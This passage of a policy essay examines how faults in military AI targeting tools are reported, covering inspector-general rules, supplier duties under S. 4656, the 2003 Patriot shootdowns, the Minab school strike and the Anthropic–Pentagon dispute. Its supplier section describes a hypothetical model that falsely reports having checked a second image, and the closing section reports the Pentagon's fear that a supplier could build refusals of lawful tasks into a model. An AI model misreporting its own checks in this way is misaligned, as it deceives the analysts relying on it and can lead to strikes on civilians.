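On 30 September 2025 Hegseth signed a memo on how inspectors general handle complaints. MeriTalk's *Hegseth orders IG overhaul sparks oversight alarm* reported that the memo requires a "credibility assessment" of every complaint within seven days. Officials must dismiss complaints they find not credible, including those that come more than a year after the alleged incident or contain no new evidence. They must also track people who file repetitive or "frivolous" complaints. ABC Audio's *What Hegseth’s policy memos say about hazing, harassment in the military* (2025) specified that the seven days are working days and noted that the inspector general was investigating Hegseth's own handling of classified material at the time.

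Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) added that the complainant, the subject of the complaint and the subject's commander must get an update every 14 days. The memo also told the military departments to explore using AI, with human oversight, to meet its timeline. Task & Purpose reported that the AI was meant for the credibility assessment, so it might help screen complaints that are themselves about AI.

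Hegseth gave several reasons. He told senior officers that the process had been "weaponized, putting complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat", according to Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025). Air University's *Hegseth says promotions retention to be based on meritocracy not quotas* gives a more considered argument, that leaders avoid necessary risks because they fear a mistake will spoil a spotless record. He also called existing policies "inefficient and inconsistent", according to a news story that the law firm Tully Legal reposted. The complaint about inefficiency has some basis, since an average of 526 days was bad for both the accused and the accuser.

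Critics mostly objected to the criteria. The House Oversight Democrats' *Letter to Pete Hegseth* called the deadlines "unreasonable, potentially unlawful" and said the memo did not specify who would assess credibility. Faith Williams of POGO told Nextgov that the credibility assessment and regular updates could help, but that the memo seemed to be based on an assumption that complaints were false or malicious. A defence official quoted in the story on Tully Legal's site saw "a hostility to a complex process". According to the same story, the seven-day limit could lead to more rejections, and writing updates could leave less time for investigations.

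Reports disagreed about whether Hegseth's 2025 memo ended anonymity for complainants. Rapid City Post's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog* (2025) reported that the memo ordered the inspector general to identify anyone who complained, while other accounts described only the tracking of repeat complainants. On 6 October 2026, Hegseth announced a further policy that sharply limits anonymous complaints and requires claims to meet a credibility standard, according to J News Network's *Hegseth orders Pentagon overhaul of inspector-general complaint rules* (2026). He argued that commanders needed relief from too many frivolous complaints. J News Network is a small Ohio outlet, so its account needs some caution. If it is right, the 2025 memo had probably not ended anonymity, since the 2026 policy still had anonymous complaints to limit.

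These rules work badly for complaints about AI. A supplier may have dropped the dusty images 14 months before anyone in the Gulf saw a false launcher, and a strict official could count the year from that decision. Someone who reports the same fault each time it returns can look like a repeat complainant, although the repetition is the best evidence that the fault is real. The logs that would make a complaint credible may be on a server that the analyst cannot open, and seven working days is little time to get them. A sensible inspector general could address these problems by treating each new error as new evidence and asking for the logs immediately. The memo cannot change section 1034, which already requires inspectors general to decide quickly whether an allegation of reprisal deserves an investigation.

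### The protection in the House draft

The House Armed Services Committee's May draft of the defence bill would give the AI reporting programme its own protection clause. If a person uses the programme's protected reporting process in good faith, the secretary would have to ensure that the department does not take adverse contract or personnel action against them, or otherwise retaliate, "on the basis of that report alone".

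The word "alone" greatly weakens the clause. Suppose the sergeant reports the lorries and has also been late for two shifts. The section head gives the sergeant the lowest evaluation in the unit and admits that both the report and the lateness played a part. Other sergeants who were late twice received average evaluations.

| Test | Would the sergeant win? |
|---|---|
| Civilian employees: was the report a contributing factor? | Yes, unless the department shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway |
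| Section 1034: would the superior have done the same without the report? | Yes, because lateness alone earned others an average evaluation |
| House draft: did the superior act on the basis of the report alone? | Probably not, because lateness was also a reason |

Read literally, the draft permits retaliation by any superior who can point to a second reason, and a reason such as past lateness is easy to find. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, Wiley's commentary on the draft, also warned that the wording may protect contractors less than they hope.

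The drafters may have chosen "alone" for a better reason. It leaves the department free to act on a defect that a supplier reports, and a supplier should not be able to save a failing contract by reporting its own defects. But they could have achieved this by barring retaliation for the report while expressly allowing any action over the defect that the department would have taken however it learned of it.

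The clause would add to existing law, so the sergeant could still rely on section 1034 where it applies. The weak wording matters most for people with no other protection, who might include a supplier's engineer who reports a slow decline in accuracy that breaks no contract term. Because the clause restrains "the Department", it may not stop the supplier from dismissing the engineer. It does give the supplier new protection, since section 4701 protects employees but does not shield their employer from losing a contract.

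The clause has other gaps. Section 1034 protects reports based on a reasonable belief, but the draft protects reports of "covered" incidents and vulnerabilities, so it is unclear whether it protects someone who honestly reports an error that the official later decides was not material. The draft requires procedures to protect sensitive, proprietary and classified information, but it does not expressly protect the reporter's name. It also names no body to hear complaints of retaliation and sets no deadline or burden of proof. The secretary could supply all of these in regulations.

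### The case for a protected route

Some reports implicate the reporter's superior, who has power over the reporter's career. People will withhold some of these reports unless they can safely take them to someone else.

Some reports will implicate a superior. The superior may have changed a setting, used a tool beyond its tested purpose, told analysts to check faster or assured a general that the system was ready. With AI, a superior can also be implicated without doing anything wrong. A commander who sincerely trusted the tool and used it for 200 strikes has a strong reason not to want to hear that it was unreliable.

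The superior's power is just as real. American officers have to keep winning promotion or leave, and one lukewarm evaluation can be enough to stop them. A superior can do this with faint praise, without writing anything false, and that is very difficult to prove as a reprisal. Research on why people stay silent is relevant to how many reports this suppresses, but the argument holds if only some of those reports are serious.

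It is uncertain whether the legal protection makes people feel safe enough to report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sergeant sees a 20 per cent chance that reporting will do lasting damage to their career. A remedy that reverses one such case in twenty lowers the risk only to 19 per cent. Keeping the sergeant's name from the section head in half of all cases lowers it to 10 per cent. Limits on anonymous complaints could therefore matter more than the wording of the statutes, because anonymity prevents some of the damage that an investigation can only try to repair later.

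Anonymity offers less protection in a small unit. If only five analysts use the tool and one of them has complained about lorries all week, the section head can guess who made the report. Section 1034 partly addresses this by protecting people whom a superior only suspects of reporting. A protected route can also help even if no one uses it, because a section head who knows that any of five analysts could call the inspector general has less to gain from hiding the problem.

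An inspector general cannot give the brigade orders, and the sergeant must keep obeying lawful ones. These limits address the objection from unity of command, which is that an army can't function if subordinates take their doubts to outsiders. On this view, the commander would be the last to know, and soldiers would learn to treat orders as open to appeal. The commander may not stay uninformed for long, since Hegseth's memo requires updates to the subject's commander every 14 days. In this case the subject is the section head, so the brigade commander would receive them.

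The objection is stronger when a strike is imminent, because an inspector general cannot stop it. The sergeant should first tell someone who can, going over the section head to the brigade commander if necessary, and make the protected disclosure afterwards. But sergeants should not always have to go to their superior first, because that would warn a superior who is hiding something and give them time to delete the logs.

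Secrecy makes protected reporting harder, mainly by limiting who can receive a report. An inspector general's staff can hold clearances and read complaints on classified networks. But few investigators have access to the most restricted programmes, so the department would need to clear some in advance. A lawful route probably also reduces leaks, because people who can report classified concerns through it have less reason to call a journalist. This is hard to prove, since nobody can count the leaks that did not happen.

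Some complaints are malicious. Some current and former officials told Reuters, in a story carried by StratNews Global, that people use complaints to settle scores, and that a complaint can delay a promotion or even a retirement. A malicious complaint can delay an innocent officer's career by a year. One official who approved of the memo hoped it would give investigators more time for important cases.

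A quick first check therefore helps both the accused and the investigators. It should test whether the claim could be true and whether evidence exists, regardless of the complainant's motive, since a sergeant who hates the section head may still be right about the lorries. Many claims about AI are easier to check than claims about a superior's temper. If the system keeps proper logs, they will show whether someone lowered the confidence setting, when, and from which account. An investigator who gets the logs in the first week can quickly clear an innocent section head or confirm the sergeant's claim.

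## Passing warnings between units and allies

Lateral reporting means passing a warning to other units or allied forces rather than upward. While an inspector general or a safety office investigates a faulty AI tool, analysts in another brigade may still be using it. A lateral warning lets them take precautions while commanders and engineers work out what is wrong. The sender usually has no authority over the recipients, so the warning is information, not an order.

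### Why upward reports can miss a shared fault

Suppose an update makes the launcher-finding tool start marking fire engines as missile launchers. Forty units use the tool, and each sees the mistake once a month. Each unit's rule is to report an error when the same kind happens three times in a month. No unit reaches three, so nobody reports it, and the people who could repair the tool don't hear about the 40 errors a month.

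Real errors would be spread less evenly. If each unit averages one a month, it has about an 8 per cent chance of seeing three or more in a given month, so about three of the 40 units would report. Their reports would cover roughly 11 of the 40 errors. The reports would also go up different chains of command, where each would look like a single unit having a bad month.

In the even version of the example, any three units that compared notes would count three fire engines and reach the threshold in the first month. A central office that looks for trends could also find the pattern, but only if units sent it errors below their own thresholds.

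Lateral reporting is also faster. In the earlier example, the analyst's report took three days to reach the secretary of defense. Passing a warning down through as many levels to an analyst in the Pacific would take another three days, while a direct message between the two analysts would take minutes.

Unverified warnings also spread in minutes, so a false alarm from one dirty lens could reach all 40 units, with nobody clearly responsible for correcting it. The sender can reduce this risk by marking each warning as suspected, confirmed or withdrawn, and copying it to the commander and the programme office.

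### What keeps a warning inside one unit

Classified information may go only to people who need it for their work. An analyst in the Pacific may have the same clearance as one in the Gulf but has no obvious need to know about Gulf targets. The rule exists because a satellite picture of a lorry also reveals how good the satellite is, and a target list reveals plans. But the person who holds the information has to judge who else needs it, and the analyst in the Gulf may not know that a unit in the Pacific installed the same update yesterday.

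Officials can also classify more information than they need to. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July 2026 CNN story by Cohen, reports that the Pentagon and Central Command have restricted even basic planning details about the Iran war that the services used to share. Its anonymous sources were describing operations, not software faults, but the same restrictions could easily apply to a warning about a targeting tool. A 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, but a junior analyst is badly placed to enforce it.

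The armed forces also keep unclassified, secret and top-secret material on separate networks. A reviewer or an approved transfer system must check any text before an analyst can move it from the top-secret network to the secret one. As the Pentagon puts commercial models onto its classified networks, one model could have three groups of users with no easy way to tell each other about its mistakes.

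Units using the same model can see different errors because their settings differ. Suppose one headquarters displays every launcher that the tool rates above 70 per cent confidence, and another displays only those above 90. A lorry mistaken for a launcher at 80 per cent confidence appears on the first list but not the second. The second headquarters could honestly reply that it has seen no such error, although its copy of the model has the same flaw. In other cases, a warning does not apply elsewhere. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse in Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. A useful warning therefore has to include the settings and conditions in which the error appeared.

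Warnings are harder to pass to allies than between American units. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so allied officers may be using software closely related to the American version. But American staff mark a lot of intelligence as not releasable to foreigners, and a disclosure officer has to approve its release to each country. A British officer sitting beside the American who wrote a warning may be unable to read it, even though an American in Hawaii can. The supplier's contract may also restrict what the Pentagon can tell another customer about the software. Britain or Australia would have similar rules about sending warnings to the United States.

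### Shorter alerts, common formats and shared records

Intelligence agencies already have a way to share part of a secret. They write a version without the sources and methods, often below a "tear line" in the full report, so that they can pass it to people with lower clearances. The analyst's alert about the lorries might read:

> The current version of the launcher tool may mark civilian lorries as launchers in poor visibility. One unit had four cases in two days. The fault is suspected but not confirmed. Check every launcher the tool marks against a second image.

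The alert leaves out the pictures, the places and the unit's name. It also replaces "dust" with "poor visibility", which reveals slightly less to an enemy. Recipients cannot judge the evidence, but knowing what precaution to take matters more to them, and anyone with the right clearance can ask for the full report. The alert still needs protection because it reveals a weakness. Someone also has to prepare it in a releasable form from the start, because if the analyst writes only the full version, a disclosure officer may take days to decide what to remove.

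When the US Army finds a dangerous defect in a helicopter, it sends a safety-of-flight message to every unit that flies the type, and the message can ground the whole fleet. The Army can reach every unit because it knows which ones have the helicopter. There may not be a complete list of users for an AI model that users have adapted and built into other tools.

Without a common report format, one unit may record a fault as "false launcher", another as "vehicle misidentified" and a third as "bad track", and nobody will realise that they mean the same fault. Since 1999, computer security specialists have given each publicly known software flaw a single number, so that a bank and a hospital can tell whether they are discussing the same one. A numbered list of known AI faults, with fixed fields for the version, settings and conditions, would let military units do the same. An ally could use the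 number even if it could not see the details.

Lessons-learned databases keep this knowledge after the people who gained it have moved on. The Army has had a centre for collecting lessons since 1985, and the Joint Staff runs a database for all the services. These work well for an officer who has time to search them while planning an exercise, but they are of little use to an analyst who doesn't suspect a problem and so never looks. Entries about AI faults should appear in the tool itself, next to the kind of recommendation they concern.

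GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. It found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from such purchases. The White House budget office had told agencies to share what they learned through a central online repository, but officials at all four said they were not ready to, because their own policies did not require them to record lessons.

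In a case very similar to that of the launcher tool, the disaster agency FEMA used a model to find damaged buildings in aerial images. Staff noticed that it struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but did not write these problems down for colleagues. FEMA then extended its use of the supplier for another 12 months, so staff in other parts of the country could have run into the same errors without warning. FEMA has since retired the system.

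Maven was also in the sample. Its early contracts lacked clear requirements, and officials found they could not hold suppliers to account for weekly deliveries. They added performance measures to follow-on contracts. Other military buyers would want to know this, but no Pentagon policy required anyone to record it for them.

GAO recommended that each agency require its officials to collect lessons and send them to the repository, and all four agreed. The sample was too small to represent every federal purchase, and the auditors were studying contracts, not faults in combat. A web-based repository for the whole government works well for sharing contract clauses but can't be used for a classified weakness in a targeting tool. Still, the agencies were not sharing even their lessons about contracts, which are much easier to share than lessons about targets.

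### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In an older and deadlier case, a fault in the Patriot air defence system recurred within days during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot is ground-based, and its computer classifies the objects on its radar and can fire at them with or without an operator's approval. It did not use a trained model, so the case offers no evidence about how such models fail. The case is useful for studying how warnings are passed on because many batteries had the same system and the first failure became public almost at once.

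Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

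The next day a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile that damaged it but hurt nobody. On 2 April, ten days after the loss of the Tornado, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

Coalition officials acknowledged on 23 March that a Patriot had probably hit the Tornado. By that evening, the Army had good reason to think that the system could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, although it did not yet know why. It is less clear what other batteries learned over the next ten days. News of the shootdown certainly spread, and later accounts of the Karbala incident describe launchers on standby, which suggests that crews were being more careful. When a false missile track appeared,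 an officer ordered the launchers to readiness, apparently only to prepare for a shot, but the system was in an automatic mode and fired.

The wording of a warning would have mattered. An alert that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles would have been accurate but would not have covered the second shootdown, because the system made a different misclassification. A broader alert, that any missile track might be a friendly aircraft, would have covered both, but it would also have made crews hesitate over real missiles while Iraq was firing ballistic missiles. After a single incident, nobody could be sure how broad the warning should be.

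The British board of inquiry into the Tornado, which published its findings in May 2004, judged that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had concentrated on general threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was also working largely alone because much of its communications equipment had not yet arrived. It therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had, although information that might have saved the aircraft was probably available a short distance away.

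In January 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported weaknesses in identifying friendly aircraft, in combining information from different units, and in a way of operating that relied heavily on automation. The identification problem had shown up in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had made sure it was fully fixed. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, creating millions of occasions when a battery might observe a friendly aircraft. At that scale, a one-in-a-million failure will probably happen, although almost every crew will find the system reliable.

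The Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, to examine the human factors in the shootdowns. He found that designers had automated the system without thinking enough about what the crew would still have to do. Operators mostly watched a machine that was usually right, and their training drilled them in routines but didn't teach them when to doubt it. In a 2017 paper, Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

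This limits what lateral reporting could have achieved. A message to every battery on 23 March might have helped, but a crew with one minute to decide and little practice in questioning the computer could have read it and still fired. The Army would also have needed to change the automatic settings, which requires an order.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Other estimates are lower, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, gives about 120 children.

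Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next door. Officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the main target database. Sources also told The Washington Post (2026) that the probable cause was an error in the intelligence behind the target list. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what follows relies on anonymous officials, though several news organisations have reported much the same account.

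Information that could have prevented the strike very probably existed. In 2019 an analyst recorded in a digital intelligence tool that the site had changed. According to The Decoder, the tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting the entry. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine asked why staff had kept revalidating the school as a military target, and "What formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about potential targets?" (Senator Kaine's office, 2026).

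This was a clear failure of lateral reporting. The analyst noticed the change but recorded it in a system that the people choosing targets did not use, which was enough to keep the note from having any effect.

A second warning did reach the people approving strikes. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's reporting on alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that prompted users to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed these alerts. According to Cohen, two of CNN's sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war and linked it directly to the strike on the school.

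The analyst's note might have made a difference, even though commanders ignored warnings that files were old. An alert about an old file could apply to a large share of the targets in a country that the United States had not bombed on this scale before, and most old files are still correct. A note that a building appears to have become a school applies to one target and gives a reason to remove it. Commanders in a hurry might well act on such a note even if they dismissed alerts about old files.

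Analysts might also have caught the error through target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine in which they check the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. A Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians might have pressed for vetting, but WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reports that Hegseth had scaled the office back dramatically.

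The military shared the lessons of the strike poorly. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that it had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Analysts normally assess a notable strike in three stages, and they had finished the first two within a week. The DIA almost always carries out the third, a full review of the intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered it. Investigators had also interviewed the service members involved. Cohen's sources said that Central Command "locked down" this material and let only a handful of officers see it, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

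A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the strike clearly needed an investigation by someone outside Central Command and the agencies involved, and that this inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. That reasoning has some merit, because the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own work. The official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of mistakes.

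Those reasons justify choosing an outside investigator and taking time over blame, but they do not explain why a short warning had to wait. Central Command could have told every targeting team to check old entries against recent images, without revealing any testimony or admitting fault. It may have done so internally, but the public accounts do not establish whether it did. The type of inquiry probably made sharing harder. Reuters (2026) identified it as a "15-6" investigation, an administrative inquiry that usually takes sworn statements and can lead to discipline. A separate safety investigation, like those for aircraft, could have produced warnings for other units while the 15-6 inquiry continued.

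Congress has also struggled to get the findings. Lawmakers say the outside investigator submitted a first version in April. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators asked for the complete report and an unclassified version by 20 July. According to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), the Pentagon was planning in mid-October to withhold the report until after the November elections. No public release appears to have followed.

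The role of AI is much less certain than the role of the old data. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises a talk in which the Pentagon's AI chief explained that, in the campaign, Maven combined intelligence, matched targets with the units best placed to strike them, and generated plans of attack. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets. Both accounts can be true if Claude ranked or assembled targets already in the database.

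In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that people were at fault and that early speculation about AI had been wrong. That fits the evidence so far, because a person could have made this mistake with a paper list. But it was an early account from unnamed sources, and it mainly covered whether an AI system misidentified the school. AI could have contributed in other ways. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that outdated data can pass through a decision-support system straight into a decision to use force, even with a human formally in control. A tool that takes a wrong entry from a database and presents it neatly beside a munition and a flight path may make it look as if someone has checked the entry.

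Speed may also have contributed. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), published on 16 September, covers a congressional hearing where witnesses argued that AI shortens the time people have to intervene, so human approval may not amount to control. If software let planners prepare far more strikes than analysts could re-verify, that could help explain why commanders bypassed the alerts. Nobody has shown publicly that this happened. To find out, investigators would need to know whether the school's entry passed through Maven, whether the alert about old data was still visible there, and how long anyone spent looking at it.

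Some targeting experts want more automation as a result of the strike. They told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare the target database with public sources such as Google Maps and flag any mismatch for a person to examine. This check might well have flagged the school, and it would not have depended on an analyst's note reaching the right database. But commanders would still have had to examine the flag, and they did not do that with the alerts they already had.

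## Reports from the companies that supply AI

The company that built a model may find a fault in its own tests, or through a civilian customer, before the armed forces do. Somebody then has to get the warning to the analysts using the model, possibly in the middle of a campaign.

### What a supplier knows and what it cannot see

A supplier knows what went into its model. In the lorry example, the supplier's engineers could look up how many dusty images they used in training, while the brigade commander can only guess from the results. The engineers also know what changed between versions and how the model scored on tests before release, including any tests it failed.

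The maker of a general-purpose model also hears from its other customers. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 requests. A commercial service that handles 10 million requests a day would produce the fault about 1,000 times a day, and some of the affected users would complain. A headquarters that makes 500 requests a day would see it once every 20 days on average, and the analyst on duty would probably dismiss it.

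This advantage disappears when a fault depends on military data. Civilian customers do not ask a model to find missile launchers, so they will never discover that it confuses launchers with lorries. The armed forces do their sensitive work on classified networks, where suppliers' usual monitoring does not reach. Company staff need a clearance and a reason before they can see the requests, the answers or the strikes that followed. A contractor that runs a platform day to day may have cleared engineers sitting beside the users, while the maker of a language model inside that platform may see nothing. In May 2026, as Vincent reported, eight companies agreed to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks, so more suppliers will have this problem.

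### The reporting duty in S. 4656

Section 5 of U.S. Senate bill S. 4656, which is not law, would add a reporting clause to the Pentagon's contracts with companies that supply frontier models. New contracts would include the clause from 30 days after enactment, and the Pentagon would have to add it to older ones within 90 days. The clause would cover any model the company develops, hosts or provides, so a company could have to report a problem that first appears at a civilian customer.

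The bill would give companies 72 hours from discovery to make a first report of theft of model weights, attempts by foreign adversaries to gain access, a compromised supply chain, or tampering with training data or safety systems. They would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or concerning model behaviour. The secretary of defense could also require notice of other incidents, but the bill sets no deadline for those.

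These deadlines make sense for security, because investigators are more likely to catch a thief in the first few days. But an analyst may need to hear about a model that has started to invent evidence sooner than about stolen weights, because only the invented evidence makes the next day's target list less accurate. At the pace of the Iran campaign, American forces would strike about 2,400 targets in seven days.

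The seven-day period starts when the company discovers a behaviour that the Pentagon's guidance lists, or one that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. A company therefore could not wait until it was certain to report. The wording fits vulnerabilities less well, since a weakness in access controls is not a behaviour.

The first report goes to the under secretary for research and engineering. It must describe what the company knows about the incident, the model affected, the likely cause, any stolen or altered data, and the steps taken so far. It must also assess the effect on the Pentagon's missions, though a supplier that cannot see how its model is used in classified work can hardly do this. The company sends updates as it learns more.

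The secretary must then pass the report to six recipients:

- the contracting officer, who manages the contract;
- the Pentagon's AI office, now the Super Intelligence Office;
- the chief information officer;
- the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment;
- the National Security Agency's AI Security Center;
- the head of Cyber Command.

The secretary may add others. The armed services committees of both chambers must receive notice within seven days after the Pentagon receives a first report or discovers an incident itself.

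The drafting has two mistakes. Initial reports go to the under secretary, but the duty to pass reports on covers those "submitted to the Secretary". The deadline for telling Congress refers to reports under subsection (b), which is about guidance, but the reports are in subsection (c). A reluctant official could use these mistakes to delay, though a sensible one would overlook them.

### The October bill

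The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Banks and Gillibrand proposed in October, has similar deadlines. According to Vincent, companies would report national security incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying conduct within seven days. The secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations.

The October bill is broader in that it would also require companies to describe their security practices and who has access to their model weights, and to certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate. The Pentagon would therefore receive regular information about a supplier even when nothing had gone wrong.

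S. 4656 has no equivalent of the October bill's $100 million threshold, but it covers only models that the secretary has designated. A small company that makes a specialised tool for finding launchers could therefore fall outside both bills.

The seven-day period also seems to start later under the October bill, when the company discovers that the problem is material. Suppose engineers notice an obviously serious fault on the 1st of the month, and a company committee agrees on the 22nd that it is material. The report would be due on the 8th under S. 4656, and on the 29th under the October bill as Vincent describes it.

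The sponsors' priorities differ somewhat. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks emphasised theft by adversaries and insiders. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* reports that Banks worked on a similar reporting duty in the annual defence bill. A milder House proposal, which Representative Jackson of Texas offered in June, would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance on insider threats (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether the December text of the defence bill contains any reporting duty for suppliers.

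### What suppliers must already report

A standard clause in defence contracts requires companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, which already covers some AI risks. Companies must also preserve images of the affected systems for 90 days, and the clause extends to subcontractors who handle sensitive military information. A company must report an intruder who copies military drawings from its server. It might not have to report the theft of a commercial model's weights if the server held no sensitive military information. The clause does not require a report when a model starts inventing sources, because no one has broken into a system.

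Last year's defence act required the Pentagon to develop security practices for AI contractors, covering insider threats, poisoned data and tampering. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the Pentagon must write these practices into its purchasing rules or take similar action, after weighing the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing down AI. An update to Congress was due on 16 June 2026. The practices are meant to keep attackers out, so a supplier could follow all of them without reporting an ordinary fault.

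Under NSPM-11, President Trump's June memorandum, suppliers should tell the Pentagon about a material update before they deliver it, but they may not have to report that an earlier update made the model worse. Individual contracts may require more, though the Pentagon publishes few of their terms.

Rules on defective parts come closer to what an operator needs. A federal rule adopted in 2019 required suppliers of many common parts to report serious defects within 60 days to a database shared by agencies and contractors. Another buyer of the same part could see the warning without waiting for a senior official to forward it. Sixty days is far too long for a targeting tool, and the rule largely exempted commercial products, but a faster version for AI models would be useful.

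### One report from supplier to analyst

Suppose an insurance company uses a language model to compare photographs of damaged cars. A clerk notices that the model sometimes writes "confirmed against second image" when it has not opened it, and the supplier's engineers reproduce the fault. Analysts in the Gulf use the same model to summarise the evidence for each launcher on their target list, where the check against a second image is supposed to catch lorries mistaken for launchers.

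The supplier's lawyers first have to decide whether this is a reportable incident under S. 4656. It looks like deceptive behaviour, which the bill lists, although an engineer might call it a simple error. Whether the fault poses a significant risk to the Pentagon depends on how the Pentagon uses the model, which the supplier cannot see. If the lawyers are cautious, they will report it.

| Day | Step | Deadline in S. 4656 |
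|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engineers confirm the fault | The seven days begin |
| 7 | The supplier reports to the under secretary | Seven days |
| Unknown | The secretary forwards the report to the six recipients | None |
| 14 | The secretary notifies Congress | Seven days after the report arrives |
| Unknown | Somebody works out which units use the model to check images | No such duty |
| Unknown | The analysts in the Gulf learn of the fault | No such duty |

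The dates are the latest the bill allows, and a good supplier would telephone on the first day. But if everyone takes the full time, members of Congress could learn about the fault before the analysts do, without anyone breaking the law.

Section 5 does not name anyone who must tell the operators. The AI office could do it, since it runs shared platforms and should know where the model is installed. The contracting officer could too, but may know much more about the contract than about the users. Each might reasonably assume that the other had sent a warning. The secretary could add Central Command to the recipients, but only after somebody realised that its analysts were using the model in this way.

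The bill's documentation and training requirements would mostly help with failures that the Pentagon already knew about at the time of approval. Section 5 does not require anyone to update the documentation or training when a supplier reports something new.

A small amendment could close the gap by adding a short notice for users to the supplier's report and giving the secretary 24 hours to send it to every unit with access to the model. In this case the notice would tell analysts to open the second image themselves. Suppliers might send too many notices to protect themselves from blame, but the AI office could combine the minor ones, provided it immediately sent anything that might affect a strike.

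The bill has a similar gap when the analysts discover the fault first. The secretary must tell Congress about any covered incident but does not have to tell the supplier, whose engineers are the ones who can repair the model.

The duty may also not cover models supplied through another company. S. 4656 covers a company that develops or provides a frontier model "to the Department under a covered contract", and section 5 does not mention subcontractors. If the analysts get the language model as part of another company's platform, the model's maker could argue that it has no such contract. The platform company would probably still have to report the fault, but only after the maker told it.

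### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier may also object to how the armed forces use its model, even if the model works. The best-known case is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

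Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's account of what followed. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

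Claude was reportedly in use within Maven when the Iran campaign began, the day after the deadline. Either side could cite this, since it shows both how much the Pentagon had come to depend on a supplier it was arguing with and that it trusted Claude enough to use it in a war.

The Pentagon argues that the law and elected leaders set the limits on military force, and that a contractor should not add its own. It wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In its view, a commander cannot plan an operation around software that may refuse a lawful task, or wait while a company decides whether a mission breaches its terms. It also argues that a supplier could build a refusal into the next version. The appeals court accepted this last point, with the majority holding that the department had "reasonably feared" such manipulation (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic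 a supply chain risk*).

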